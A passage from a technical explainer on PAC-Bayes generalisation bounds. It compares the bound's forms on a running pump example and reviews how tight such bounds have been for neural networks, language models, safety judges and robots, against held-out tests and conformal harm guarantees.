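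The square-root form follows from this one by *Pinsker's inequality*, $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$. It is nearly exact for risks around one half, where the results of coin tosses vary most. At an empirical risk of 0.5, both bounds in the example would be about 0.573. But a coin that rarely lands heads varies much less, and Pinsker's inequality does not account for this. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) states that the step loosens the bound significantly when the empirical risk is close to zero.

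At an empirical risk of zero, the binary KL form gives $1-e^{-B}$, or 0.011 in the example, while the square-root form gives 0.074. Apart from the logarithmic term, the first bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the second only to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\rho$ equals the prior, so that the data have had no influence, and we leave out the factor $2\sqrt{n}$, then $1-e^{-B}$ becomes $1-\delta^{1/n}$, which is the zero-failure bound. Including the factor raises the 95% bound for 1,000 clean trials from 0.0030 to 0.0071.

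Maurer shrank this factor from $2n$ to $2\sqrt{n}$ and proved the result for any loss between 0 and 1. He showed that $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(f)\|R(f))}$ has an average of at most $2\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is at least 8, then continued much as in the proof above. With 10,000 observations, this lowers a bound's failure probability from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000. For losses of 0 or 1, the average is also at least $\sqrt{n}$ unless the risk is exactly 0 or 1, so Maurer concludes that removing the $\sqrt{n}$ would take a completely different proof.

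Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, did without that factor, but with a number $\eta$ that the company must fix in advance:

$$R(\rho) \le \frac{1-\exp\!\big(-\eta\, r(\rho) - \tfrac{1}{n}[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\delta)]\big)}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

With the best choice, $\eta = 0.88$, the example gives 0.047. A poor guess costs something: $\eta = 2$ gives 0.057.

Catoni also studied which prior makes the expected divergence smallest. This ideal prior is the average of the PAC-Bayes posterior over all possible datasets, and the expected divergence from it equals the information that the data give about the chosen predictor. Computing this prior requires knowing the distribution of the data, so Catoni instead used *localised priors*, which favour predictors with a low true risk, and showed how to bound the divergence from them using the data. He advises practitioners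 to try the simplest bounds first, because the more elaborate ones have worse constants and may be looser in small samples.

The table compares several forms of the bound for the same example. The third and fourth replace the numerical search with an explicit formula. Alquier attributes the third to Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin.

| Form | Bound on the average risk |
|---|---|
| Linear in the divergence, $\lambda = 2{,}870$ | 0.092 |
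| Square root | 0.094 |
| $r(\rho)+\sqrt{2\,r(\rho)B}+2B$ | 0.062 |
| $\big(\sqrt{r(\rho)+B/2}+\sqrt{B/2}\big)^2$, from Rivasplata and colleagues | 0.054 |
| Binary KL | 0.048 |
| Catoni's 2007 form, $\eta = 0.88$ | 0.047 |

These bounds all have similar proofs. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) explains that a general theorem holds for any convex function that measures the gap between empirical and true risk, and that different choices of this function give the familiar versions.

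### Which risk the theorem covers

The 0.048 bounds the error rate averaged over predictors drawn from $\rho$ and future pumps from the same population. A company that draws a new predictor from $\rho$ for every pump will therefore be wrong for at most 48 pumps in 1,000 in the long run, provided that its sample was not among the 5% for which the bound can fail.

Most companies would rather use one fixed rule. If they let the predictors vote with the weights in $\rho$, the risk of the majority vote is at most twice the average risk, here 9.6%, because whenever the vote is wrong, predictors with at least half the weight are wrong. If the loss is a convex function of a numerical forecast, such as the squared error, averaging the forecasts is at least as good as drawing one at random, so the factor of two is unnecessary.

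A company can also draw a single predictor and keep it. Alquier gives a version of the linear bound for this case that replaces the divergence with the logarithm of $\rho(f)/\pi(f)$, where $f$ is the predictor drawn. The failure probability then covers an unlucky draw of the predictor as well as unlucky data.

To bound harm, one can set the loss to 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The predictors are then ways of operating the pump, and the true risk is the frequency of harm among future restarts. Calculating the bound requires knowing what would have happened in each recorded case under each way of operating. Forecasts are easy to check because one recording of a pump that leaked can test every predictor. But a record of restarts usually shows only the result of what the operator did.

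The risk in one situation can be high even when the average is low, as in the earlier example of restarts in frost, and the rarer the situation, the less the average limits its risk. If the average is at most 4.8%, the harm probability in a situation that makes up half of all restarts is at most 9.6%, since otherwise that situation alone would push the average above 4.8%. For a frost that accompanies one restart in a hundred, the same calculation gives a bound of 480%, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 100%. If the loss counts wrong forecasts instead of harm, a predictor with a 2% error rate may make all its errors on the pumps that burst.

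### Where Bayes' rule comes back

Since the linear bound holds for every $\rho$, the company may as well choose the $\rho$ that makes it smallest. For a fixed $\lambda$, this means minimising $\lambda\, r(\rho) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$. The change-of-measure inequality shows that the smallest possible value is $-\log\sum_f \pi(f)\,e^{-\lambda r(f)}$, and that the distribution which achieves it is

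$$\hat\rho(f) = \frac{\pi(f)\,e^{-\lambda r(f)}}{\sum_{f'}\pi(f')\,e^{-\lambda r(f')}}$$

This is the *Gibbs posterior*, which takes its name from statistical mechanics, where the same formula describes particles at a given temperature. A small $\lambda$ (a high temperature) leaves the weights close to the prior, while a large $\lambda$ moves nearly all the weight to the predictors with the fewest errors.

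The formula is Bayes' rule when the loss is the log loss and $\lambda = n$, as Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) show in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*. The *log loss* of a predictor that gives probabilities is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The total log loss over $n$ observations is then minus the logarithm of the likelihood, so the factor $e^{-n r(f)}$ is the likelihood and the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary posterior. The sum in the denominator is the *marginal likelihood* $Z$, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and the minimum is $-\log Z$.

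In the pump example, the three theories have total log losses of 0.42 (sound pipe), 0.89 (worn pipe) and 2.77 (cracked pipe) after four dry restarts.

| Weights on the theories | Average total log loss | KL divergence from the prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in the prior | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 |
| All on the sound pipe | 0.42 | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

The marginal likelihood is 0.376, and $-\log 0.376 = 0.98$. An operator who had given the sound pipe 80% of the prior weight, the worn pipe 15% and the cracked pipe 5% would have got a marginal likelihood of 0.589 and a sum of 0.53. A higher marginal likelihood therefore means a tighter bound. A prior that already favoured what the data support gives a tighter bound, as long as the operator chose it before seeing the data.

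Bayesians often compare models by their marginal likelihood, which tends to penalise needlessly complicated ones. Germain and colleagues offer their result as another justification for this practice, one that requires i.i.d. data but no true model. However, whether a PAC-Bayes bound agrees with the marginal likelihood depends on the bound's form. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that the penalty in the log marginal likelihood is the divergence itself, whereas in McAllester's bound it is roughly the square root of the divergence. With a divergence of 100 and 10,000 observations, the penalty per observation is 0.01 for the log marginal likelihood and about 0.07 for McAllester's bound, so the two criteria may rank models differently.

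The log loss also causes a technical problem because it has no upper limit. A theory that gives zero probability to something that then happens has infinite loss. Germain and colleagues first exclude such theories by limiting the range of the loss, then prove a version of the bound for some unbounded losses whose large values are sufficiently rare.

With $\lambda = n$, their linear bounds also contain a term that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. With $\lambda = \sqrt{n}$ the term does shrink, but the best $\rho$ is then a tempered posterior, which gives the data less influence than the ordinary posterior does. Either way, the result only bounds how well the theories predict, on average, the kind of observation in the data.

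### One inequality for both routes

The proof above closely resembles the one for the posterior weight of the true theory. The ratio of that theory's prior weight to its posterior weight is itself an average over the prior, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$\frac{P(\tau^*)}{P(\tau^*\mid D)} = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\frac{P_\tau(D)}{P_{\tau^*}(D)}$$

Each fraction on the right is nonnegative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the true theory generates the data. The corresponding quantity in PAC-Bayes is $U$, an average of the terms $e^{\lambda(R(f)-r(f))-\lambda^2/(8n)}$. Each term also has an expected value of at most 1, by Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any i.i.d. data and any loss between 0 and 1. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that either the sum of fractions or $U$ is large. The sum of fractions requires a true theory with positive prior weight because that theory's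 probabilities appear in the denominator, but $U$ does not involve a true theory.

The Bayesian proof for dependent data used Ville's inequality in place of Markov's to cover every moment at once. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, do the same for PAC-Bayes. They multiply together one factor per observation,

$$e^{\eta(R(f)-\ell_t(f))-\eta^2/8}$$

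where $\ell_t(f)$ is the loss on observation $t$ and $\eta$ plays the part of $\lambda/n$. Whatever has happened before, the average of the next factor is at most 1, so the product is a supermartingale. Its average over the prior is a supermartingale too. Change of measure and Ville's inequality then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $t$ and every $\rho$,

$$R(\rho) \le r_t(\rho) + \frac{\eta}{8} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta t}$$

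where $r_t(\rho)$ is the average empirical risk up to time $t$. As with the earlier time-uniform bounds, the company can stop whenever it likes, and it can also change $\rho$ after every observation.

For $t = n$ and $\eta = \lambda/n$ this is exactly the earlier linear bound, so covering all the other moments costs nothing at time $n$. The cost appears away from $n$, because the company has to fix $\eta$ before it knows when it will stop. Chugg and colleagues also derive a bound that averages over many values of $\eta$. After the first few observations, it adds at most

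$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(t/\delta)}{t}}$$

to the empirical risk. The table compares the two with a bound that holds at one chosen moment only. It keeps the empirical risk at 0.02, the divergence at 100 and $\delta$ at 0.05.

| Observations | Valid at this moment only | Valid always, $\eta$ tuned to 10,000 | Valid always, averaged over $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.247 | 0.415 | 0.352 |
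| 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.126 |
| 100,000 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.031 |

With a fixed $\eta$, the bound never gets closer to the empirical risk than $\eta/8$, here 0.036. The averaged version has no such floor.

The binary KL form is harder to extend because it isn't a product with one factor per observation. Chugg and colleagues rely instead on the fact that a convex function of the average loss tends to shrink as the sample grows. They apply a reversed-time version of Ville's inequality to stretches of data that double in length, then combine the stretches with a union bound. This adds a term of order $\log\log t$ and makes the bound depend on where the current stretch starts. At 10,000 observations, the bound in the example rises from 0.048 to about 0.053. This bound requires i.i.d. data. Chugg and colleagues also prove a similar bound for general convex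 functions that requires only that every ordering of the data be equally likely, as with cards drawn from a shuffled deck.

### When the data are not i.i.d.

The product of factors doesn't require independence, so the time-uniform linear bound also covers data that depend on the past. Maxime Haddouche and Benjamin Guedj independently used the same approach for losses without an upper limit, in work that Chugg and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own.

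For dependent data, though, there may be no single true risk, because the probability of a loss can differ from one observation to the next. The theorem then bounds the *conditional risk*, which is calculated by taking the probability of a loss at each observation so far, given everything that came before it, and averaging these probabilities. Chugg and colleagues caution that the bounds may be meaningless for badly behaved data or losses.

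Suppose a pump wears out over 10,000 restarts. The probability of a leak is 1% for each of the first 9,000 restarts and 10% for each of the last 1,000. The average conditional risk is 1.9%, so a 2% bound on that average would hold even though the next restart has a 10% chance of a leak. The plausible-set bound applies to the next restart, but only if the list includes a theory that correctly describes the wear.

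## How tight have PAC-Bayes bounds been in practice?

The first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for large neural networks, in 2017, were about five times the networks' error on new data. By late 2026, the closest bound exceeded the measured error by less than a tenth. But nearly all of these bounds limit how often a model gives a wrong answer, not how often it causes harm. In many of the experiments, a simple test on held-out data would have given a bound at least as good.

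### Image classifiers

Older theory gave only vacuous bounds for networks with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believe were the first non-vacuous bounds for such networks. They trained their networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection to tell 0–4 from 5–9.

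They first trained each network in the usual way, then replaced every weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the centres and widths of these distributions to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the network's random initial weights. Widening the weight distributions reduces their divergence from this prior but causes more errors.

| Network | Parameters | KL divergence (nats) | Error on test images | PAC-Bayes bound |
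|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | Vacuous |

For the smaller network, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or 0.094 nats per image over 55,000 images. With an empirical risk of 2.8%, the binary KL form of the bound gives an upper bound of 16.1% on the true risk.

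The last row is a check in which Dziugaite and Roy assigned the labels at random. Ordinary training still brought the error on the training images below 1%, but the network had only memorised them and did no better than guessing on new ones. A valid bound therefore had to be at least about 50%. The bound they obtained was vacuous because the divergence was large.

These bounds apply to networks that draw fresh random weights for every image. The original fixed-weight networks were more accurate (the smaller one had 1.8% error) but had no PAC-Bayes bound. Dziugaite and Roy note that bounds from held-out images were consistently around 3%.

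Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, got much closer by learning the prior. They trained a network on some of the images, centred the prior on its weights, and computed the bound on the rest. This is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the images used to compute the bound. They tested the method on the ten-digit version of MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

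| Data and prior | Images used for the bound | Error on test images | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random prior | 60,000 | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, prior learned from half the data | 30,000 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, prior learned from half the data | 25,000 | 16.7% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, prior learned from 70% of the data | 15,000 | 14.6% | 18.1% |

With a random prior, it was hard to get both a tight bound and an accurate network. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the MNIST network with less weight on the divergence, its test error fell to 1.5% but the bound rose to 36%.

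With a learned prior, almost all the learning took place before the PAC-Bayes step. On MNIST, the divergence between the posterior and the prior was only about 0.0001 nats per image, and the network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final network. If the prior's central network were also wrong on 1.04% of the 30,000 images not used to learn the prior, an ordinary binomial bound would limit its true error rate to about 1.1%, compared with 1.6% from PAC-Bayes.

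Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, find that this is typical. Bounds with learned priors usually come close to the bounds you would get by training on the first part of the data and testing on the second. They call the PAC-Bayes version "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

### Language models

For language models, researchers have mostly replaced the normal distributions with compression. They store the trained model as a file of $L$ bits and choose a prior that gives each such file a weight of about $2^{-L}$. Putting all the PAC-Bayes posterior weight on one file gives a divergence of about $L \log 2$, or 0.69 nats per bit. The certificate then applies to a single fixed model instead of one with randomly drawn weights, but $L$ must be small compared with the number of training examples.

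Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word. They treated each stretch of 1,024 tokens as one observation. Their best bound on how often the model's first choice for the next token is wrong was 96.17%, while random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. The bound on how often the right token is missing from the model's top 100 choices was 58.72%, compared with 99.80% for guessing.

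These bounds are non-vacuous, but the model had to be compressed so severely that it no longer produced coherent text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) prints a sample of its output, which is a string of disconnected short words and punctuation. The paper's own method counts each token as an observation. This gives far more observations, so the compressed model file can be much larger. The paper's version of GPT-2 with the best bound produces noticeably more coherent and grammatical text.

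Counting tokens changes what the bound covers. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the bound limits the conditional risk, as in the PAC-Bayes results for dependent data. This risk measures how well the model would do if the contexts in the training text stayed the same and only the next token were drawn again. A model could have a low conditional risk and still do badly on a new document about an unfamiliar subject.

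Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tighten the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. They give a worked estimate for a typical model with one parameter for every 20 training tokens, three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token:

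| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Size of the model's file | 1.2 |
| Smoothing, so that no token has a probability near zero | 0.47 |
| Storing the parameters at low precision | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, well below the 10.8 nats of random guessing. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gives the right token a geometric-mean probability of about 13.5%, whereas a bound of 3.8 nats guarantees only 2.2%. Finzi and colleagues also show that the gap between the training loss and the bound should shrink as models grow at a fixed ratio of parameters to tokens, because larger models' losses vary less and are less affected by low precision.

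A bound on next-token loss does not bound harm, because a model that predicts dangerous instructions accurately has low loss on them and may therefore be able to reproduce them for a user.

### Correct answers and safety judgements

Two papers from 2026 bound quantities closer to what users care about. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify how often a model solves a task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries whose answers a computer can check. Each set had about 440,000 to 2.5 million problems.

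The steps were as follows:

1. Train a "teacher" model by reinforcement learning, with no limit on the size of its file.
2. Train a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student keeps the original model's weights frozen and learns only 3,984 new numbers, which a fixed recipe turns into adjustments added to those weights.
3. Round each of the new numbers to one of five values, so that they fit into roughly 9,000 bits.
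4. Compute the bound for the rounded student.

A PAC-Bayes bound does not depend on the method used to find the predictor, so using a larger teacher does not loosen the student's bound. The lower bounds on the student's accuracy, which hold with 95% confidence, were 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy. They were 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, which is strong evidence that the student learned something in training that generalizes to new problems. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The bounds apply only to new problems from the same source, and a program that passes its tests may still do damage when run.

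In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound the true risk of safety judges. A judge is a language model that reads a prompt and another model's response and classifies the pair as safe or unsafe. Its true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new pair. They adapted five existing judges to four benchmarks and compared adaptation methods that change very different amounts of the model. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter judge Qwen3Guard, at 95% confidence.

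| Benchmark | Training pairs | Test error, small change | Bound, small change | Test error, standard method | Bound, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 9.7% | Vacuous |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 10.7% | Vacuous |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 11.2% | Vacuous |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 14.1% | Vacuous |

The standard method is LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model. On BeaverTails, it produced files of 0.8 million to 28 million bits, too large for a useful bound even with 300,000 examples. In the smallest version of the new method, the 8-billion-parameter judge Llama Guard needs about 80 bits: one two-bit number for each of its 32 layers, plus 16 bits for a scale that all the layers share.

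Those 80 bits, with the overhead of encoding them, come to about 63 nats. This is a lot for Egida's 792 pairs but almost nothing for BeaverTails, where the bound mainly reflects the judge's own errors. Coarser rounding tightened the bounds on the smaller benchmarks, but on the larger ones the extra errors outweighed the benefit of using fewer bits.

The certified judges were less accurate than the uncertified ones on every benchmark in the table. Choosing the judge with the best certificate for Egida would result in an error rate of 15.8% instead of 9.7%.

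A bound on the overall error rate also does little to limit missed harm. If 10% of responses are harmful, a judge that misses all of them and makes no other mistakes has an error rate of 10%, which is within a bound of 16.9%. To bound missed harm, we would have to set the loss to 1 only when the judge passes a harmful response, or compute the bound on harmful responses alone.

Lamb and colleagues also bound the squared error of the judge's probabilities, which matters when a guardrail compares those probabilities with a threshold. On BeaverTails, the bound for the same judge was 0.138 and the measured value was 0.131. A judge that always answers 50% would score 0.25. All these guarantees assume that the model producing the responses, its instructions and the mix of prompts stay the same after certification.

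### Robots in new environments

Among applications of PAC-Bayes, robotics comes closest to bounding physical harm. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021), Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar treat a whole environment, such as a room with its obstacles, as one observation. A *policy* is a rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into movements. Its loss can be 1 if the robot collides with something and 0 if it doesn't, so its true risk is the probability of a collision in a new environment.

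This solves two problems with applying PAC-Bayes to the pump. A record of pump restarts shows only the results of the procedure the operator used, whereas a simulator can run every policy in every environment. Although a robot's successive movements depend on one another, the theorem only requires the environments to be i.i.d.

Suppose a designer gives 50 policies equal prior weight, tests them in 1,000 simulated environments, and picks one that collides in 5% of the environments. The divergence of this choice from the prior is $\log 50 = 3.9$, and the binary KL bound on the collision probability is 8.9% at 95% confidence. Majumdar and colleagues choose distributions over policies by minimising bounds of this kind. They applied the method to obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and to a small drone flying among real obstacles.

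In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020), Allen Ren, Sushant Veer and Majumdar build the prior from human demonstrations, then improve the policy in further environments while keeping the bound low. Their tasks included grasping mugs and pushing objects, which they also tested on a real robot arm.

A bound from simulated environments applies to a real robot only if the simulator produces failures as often as the real world does. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, a policy with a certified 8.9% collision risk may collide much more often. Real trials avoid this problem, but they are slow and expensive, so the number of environments is usually small.

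Other work on safe control, such as CORE-RL, skips PAC-Bayes and certifies the finished policy with the zero-failure bound.

### When a held-out test is better

Once training is over, a developer can test the predictor on data that played no part in it. Only one predictor needs a guarantee, so there is no prior and no divergence. If the predictor has an error rate of $\hat r$ on $m$ held-out examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true risk is at most the largest $p$ that satisfies

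$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat r\,\|\,p) \le \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

The exact binomial calculation, which is the Clopper–Pearson method described earlier, is slightly tighter when every loss is 0 or 1.

The right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes bound, $B$, is the divergence and confidence terms divided by the number of training examples. At the same empirical risk, this bound equals the bound from $m$ held-out examples when $m = \log(1/\delta)/B$. For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, $B$ is about 0.094, so at 95% confidence roughly 32 held-out images should give as good a bound as the 55,000 training images did.

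This calculation ignores what the predictor loses by training on less data, and the result of a test on so few images depends heavily on luck. Lamb and colleagues measured the trade-off by holding out different fractions of their data. On the two small benchmarks, the held-out bound became tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound when they held out around 10%. Below that, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter by as much as 0.27. On Aegis, the held-out bound became tighter at around 1%. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

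Holding data out also lets the developer keep the most accurate model. Holding out a tenth of Egida would give 79 test pairs. If a judge adapted with standard LoRA got 8 of these wrong, which is close to its measured error rate, the exact binomial bound would be about 18%. That is half the 36% that PAC-Bayes gives for the less accurate judge.

The case for a held-out bound is even stronger for Zhu and colleagues, who had hundreds of thousands of problems. By Hoeffding's inequality, holding out 4,096 of them would give a bound within about 2 points of the measured accuracy, and they could have applied it to the teacher without any compression. In their own result for a new kind of problem, if labelled examples from the new source are available, the term for the size of the file disappears, leaving an ordinary held-out bound.

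The situation is similar for robots in simulation, because a designer can usually generate more environments. If the policy that collided in 5% of the first 1,000 environments also collides in 5% of a fresh 1,000, the binomial bound is 6.3% instead of 8.9%. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) similarly concludes that the best bounds on the true risk of neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

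In return, PAC-Bayes lets the developer train on all the data, which matters most when examples are scarce. The developer can also pick the model with the best bound from many and still rely on that bound, whereas picking the model with the best held-out test result requires a correction for the number of models tried.

The bound can be a good guide for choosing between models. In more than 600 training runs, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found a clear correlation between the bound and the test error. Lamb and colleagues chose between versions of a judge in two ways, by certificate and by error on held-out data. Choosing by certificate gave a similar average test error (21.7%, compared with 20.9%) and tighter certificates on every benchmark.

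### Guarantees about harm to individuals

*Conformal* methods use held-out data differently. They measure how unusual a new case is compared with past cases, assuming that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses this to limit the harm done by a rule that decides whom to treat, where the treatment can be a drug, a court decision or a conversation with an AI system.

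They define harm by comparison with doing nothing. Let $Y(1)$ be a person's outcome with treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Treatment harms a person if $Y(1) < Y(0)$, meaning that the outcome is bad with treatment and would have been good without it. For a rule $\hat\pi$ that decides from a person's characteristics $X$ whether to treat, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(Y(1) < Y(0) \text{ and } \hat\pi(X) = 1\big) \le \alpha$$

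where $\alpha$ is a limit that the user chooses. (It has nothing to do with the cut-off $\alpha$ for the plausible set.)

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so even a complete record isn't enough to identify who was harmed. But harm requires a bad outcome with treatment and a good one without it, and a randomised experiment shows how common each is. If 30% of treated patients do badly and 60% of untreated patients do well, treatment harms at most 30%. For people with given characteristics, the method uses whichever group gives the smaller maximum. A new person then gets treatment only if they look sufficiently unlike past cases of possible harm.

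In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size and does not require a correct model of the outcomes. Without random assignment, it holds only approximately, in large samples, and requires a good model of either who gets treated or the outcomes. Jin and Egami also applied the method to an AI intervention designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and report that the method kept the harm rate within its limit.

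This guarantee is closer to a bound on harm than any of the PAC-Bayes results for language models, but it is weaker than it may seem because its probability covers the past data and the new person together, with no separate failure probability $\delta$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the guarantee could hold even if nine datasets in ten led to a rule that harms 1% of people and the tenth led to a rule that harms 40%, because the average is 4.9%. A binomial or PAC-Bayes bound with a small $\delta$ would limit how often such a harmful rule receives a low bound on harm.

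The harm rate also counts everyone, including people the rule leaves untreated. If the rule treats 10% of people and harms half of them, the harm rate is 5% and the guarantee holds, but someone about to receive the treatment would want to know the 50% rate among those treated.

### What PAC-Bayes cannot do

Some weaknesses of PAC-Bayes are provable. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Roi Livni and Shay Moran study one of the simplest learning problems. Suppose a pump leaks whenever the pressure is above some unknown threshold. An operator can estimate the threshold as the lowest pressure at which the pump has leaked. This estimate is wrong only for pressures between the true threshold and the estimate, and no observations fell in that range.

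If the range had a probability of more than 1%, the chance that 299 observations would all miss it would be less than 5%. So, by the same reasoning as in the zero-failure bound, the risk after 299 observations is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Livni and Moran prove that PAC-Bayes cannot reproduce this result. For any method of learning thresholds, there is some distribution of pressures for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily loose. The pressures can be concentrated so closely around the true threshold that a prior spread over all possible thresholds gives almost no weight to the accurate ones.

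The problem is less severe for real measurements because they have limited precision. If a computer stores pressures and thresholds as 64-bit numbers, equal prior weights give a divergence of at most 44 nats. With 10,000 observations and no errors, the PAC-Bayes bound is then 0.5%, which is useful but looser than the 0.03% from the direct argument.

Peter Grünwald, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou (2021) reply mathematically in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*. They let the prior depend on a larger, imaginary sample that mixes the real one with other draws from the same source. The prior can then concentrate on the thresholds that matter for those pressures, which gives non-trivial bounds for this problem and many others. The drawback is that this departs from the standard theorem, which requires the prior to be fixed before any data are seen.

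PAC-Bayes ought to do best with very small samples. With 30 observations and a divergence of 2 nats, for example, a held-out test would need about 12 of the observations to match the PAC-Bayes bound, by the calculation above, and losing them could badly hurt training. Andrew Foong, Wessel Bruinsma and colleagues examined this case in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), using artificial classification problems simple enough for a computer to search for the best prior and even the best form of the bound.

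PAC-Bayes gave guarantees about as tight as those from the Chernoff bound in the formula above, a common held-out bound, but the sharpest held-out bounds did better. Foong and colleagues had tuned the prior to the type of problem, which is rarely possible in practice, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify a safety-critical system from 30 observations.

Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. For networks large enough to fit almost any labels, no bound calculated from the training data and the trained predictor can be close to the true risk for every learning method and every source of data. The same training set and trained network could come from a source on which the network does well or from one on which it has only memorised the examples, so a bound high enough to hold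 for the second source is too high to be tight for the first.

Under the theorem, a bound can still be tight for one particular network and one particular source, such as the 16.9% on BeaverTails. But it must rely on some assumption about the source, which in PAC-Bayes enters through the prior. The theorem doesn't apply to held-out tests because they use new data from the source itself.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable value depends only on the distribution of the empirical risk when predictors are drawn from the prior. The structure of the network affects this value only through that distribution. A tight bound therefore requires the prior to give enough weight to predictors that do well on the data.

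How much is enough depends on the sample size. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the prior weight belongs to predictors that make no errors on the data, and the rest are wrong half the time. With the best $\lambda$, the linear bound is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/(q\delta))}{2n}}$$

With 500 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a bound of 10% requires $q$ to be about 0.0009, or one predictor in 1,100 by weight. With 60,000 examples, the same bound requires a fraction so small that it doesn't matter for most simple problems. But a randomly chosen large network almost never classifies images well, so even a very small required fraction can be hard to reach.

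A PAC-Bayes bound can be low even when the average error under the prior is high. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with 500 observations and two predictors with equal prior weight. One makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time, so the average error under the prior is 25%, but the PAC-Bayes bound is 6.2%. PAC-Bayes can pick out good predictors that the prior already includes, but it doesn't help find a prior that includes them.

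Starting from a pretrained model is one way to get such a prior without using up the new data. In the work on safety judges, the prior favours small changes to a model that already judges safety fairly well, so 80 bits are enough to adapt it. The guarantee requires the original model to be independent of the examples used for the bound. If its developers had trained it on BeaverTails, for instance, it might have memorised some of the answers. The prior would then depend on the data, and the bound could be false much more often than the stated 5%.

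## How much tightness does higher confidence cost?

Most of these bounds loosen only slightly as the required confidence rises. Reducing the failure probability δ by a factor of 50,000, from 0.05 to one in a million, raises a typical PAC-Bayes bound by only about 4% of its value. The Bayesian bounds for dependent data can loosen much more. The weak posterior bound, which divides by the true theory's minimum weight, grows in proportion to 1/δ, and the plausible-set bound can jump from 2% to 60% after a tiny change in δ.

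### Where δ appears in each bound

The PAC-Bayes rows below use the earlier example of 10,000 observations, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a divergence of 100 nats. The last two rows assume the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01.

| Bound | How δ enters | δ = 0.05 | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
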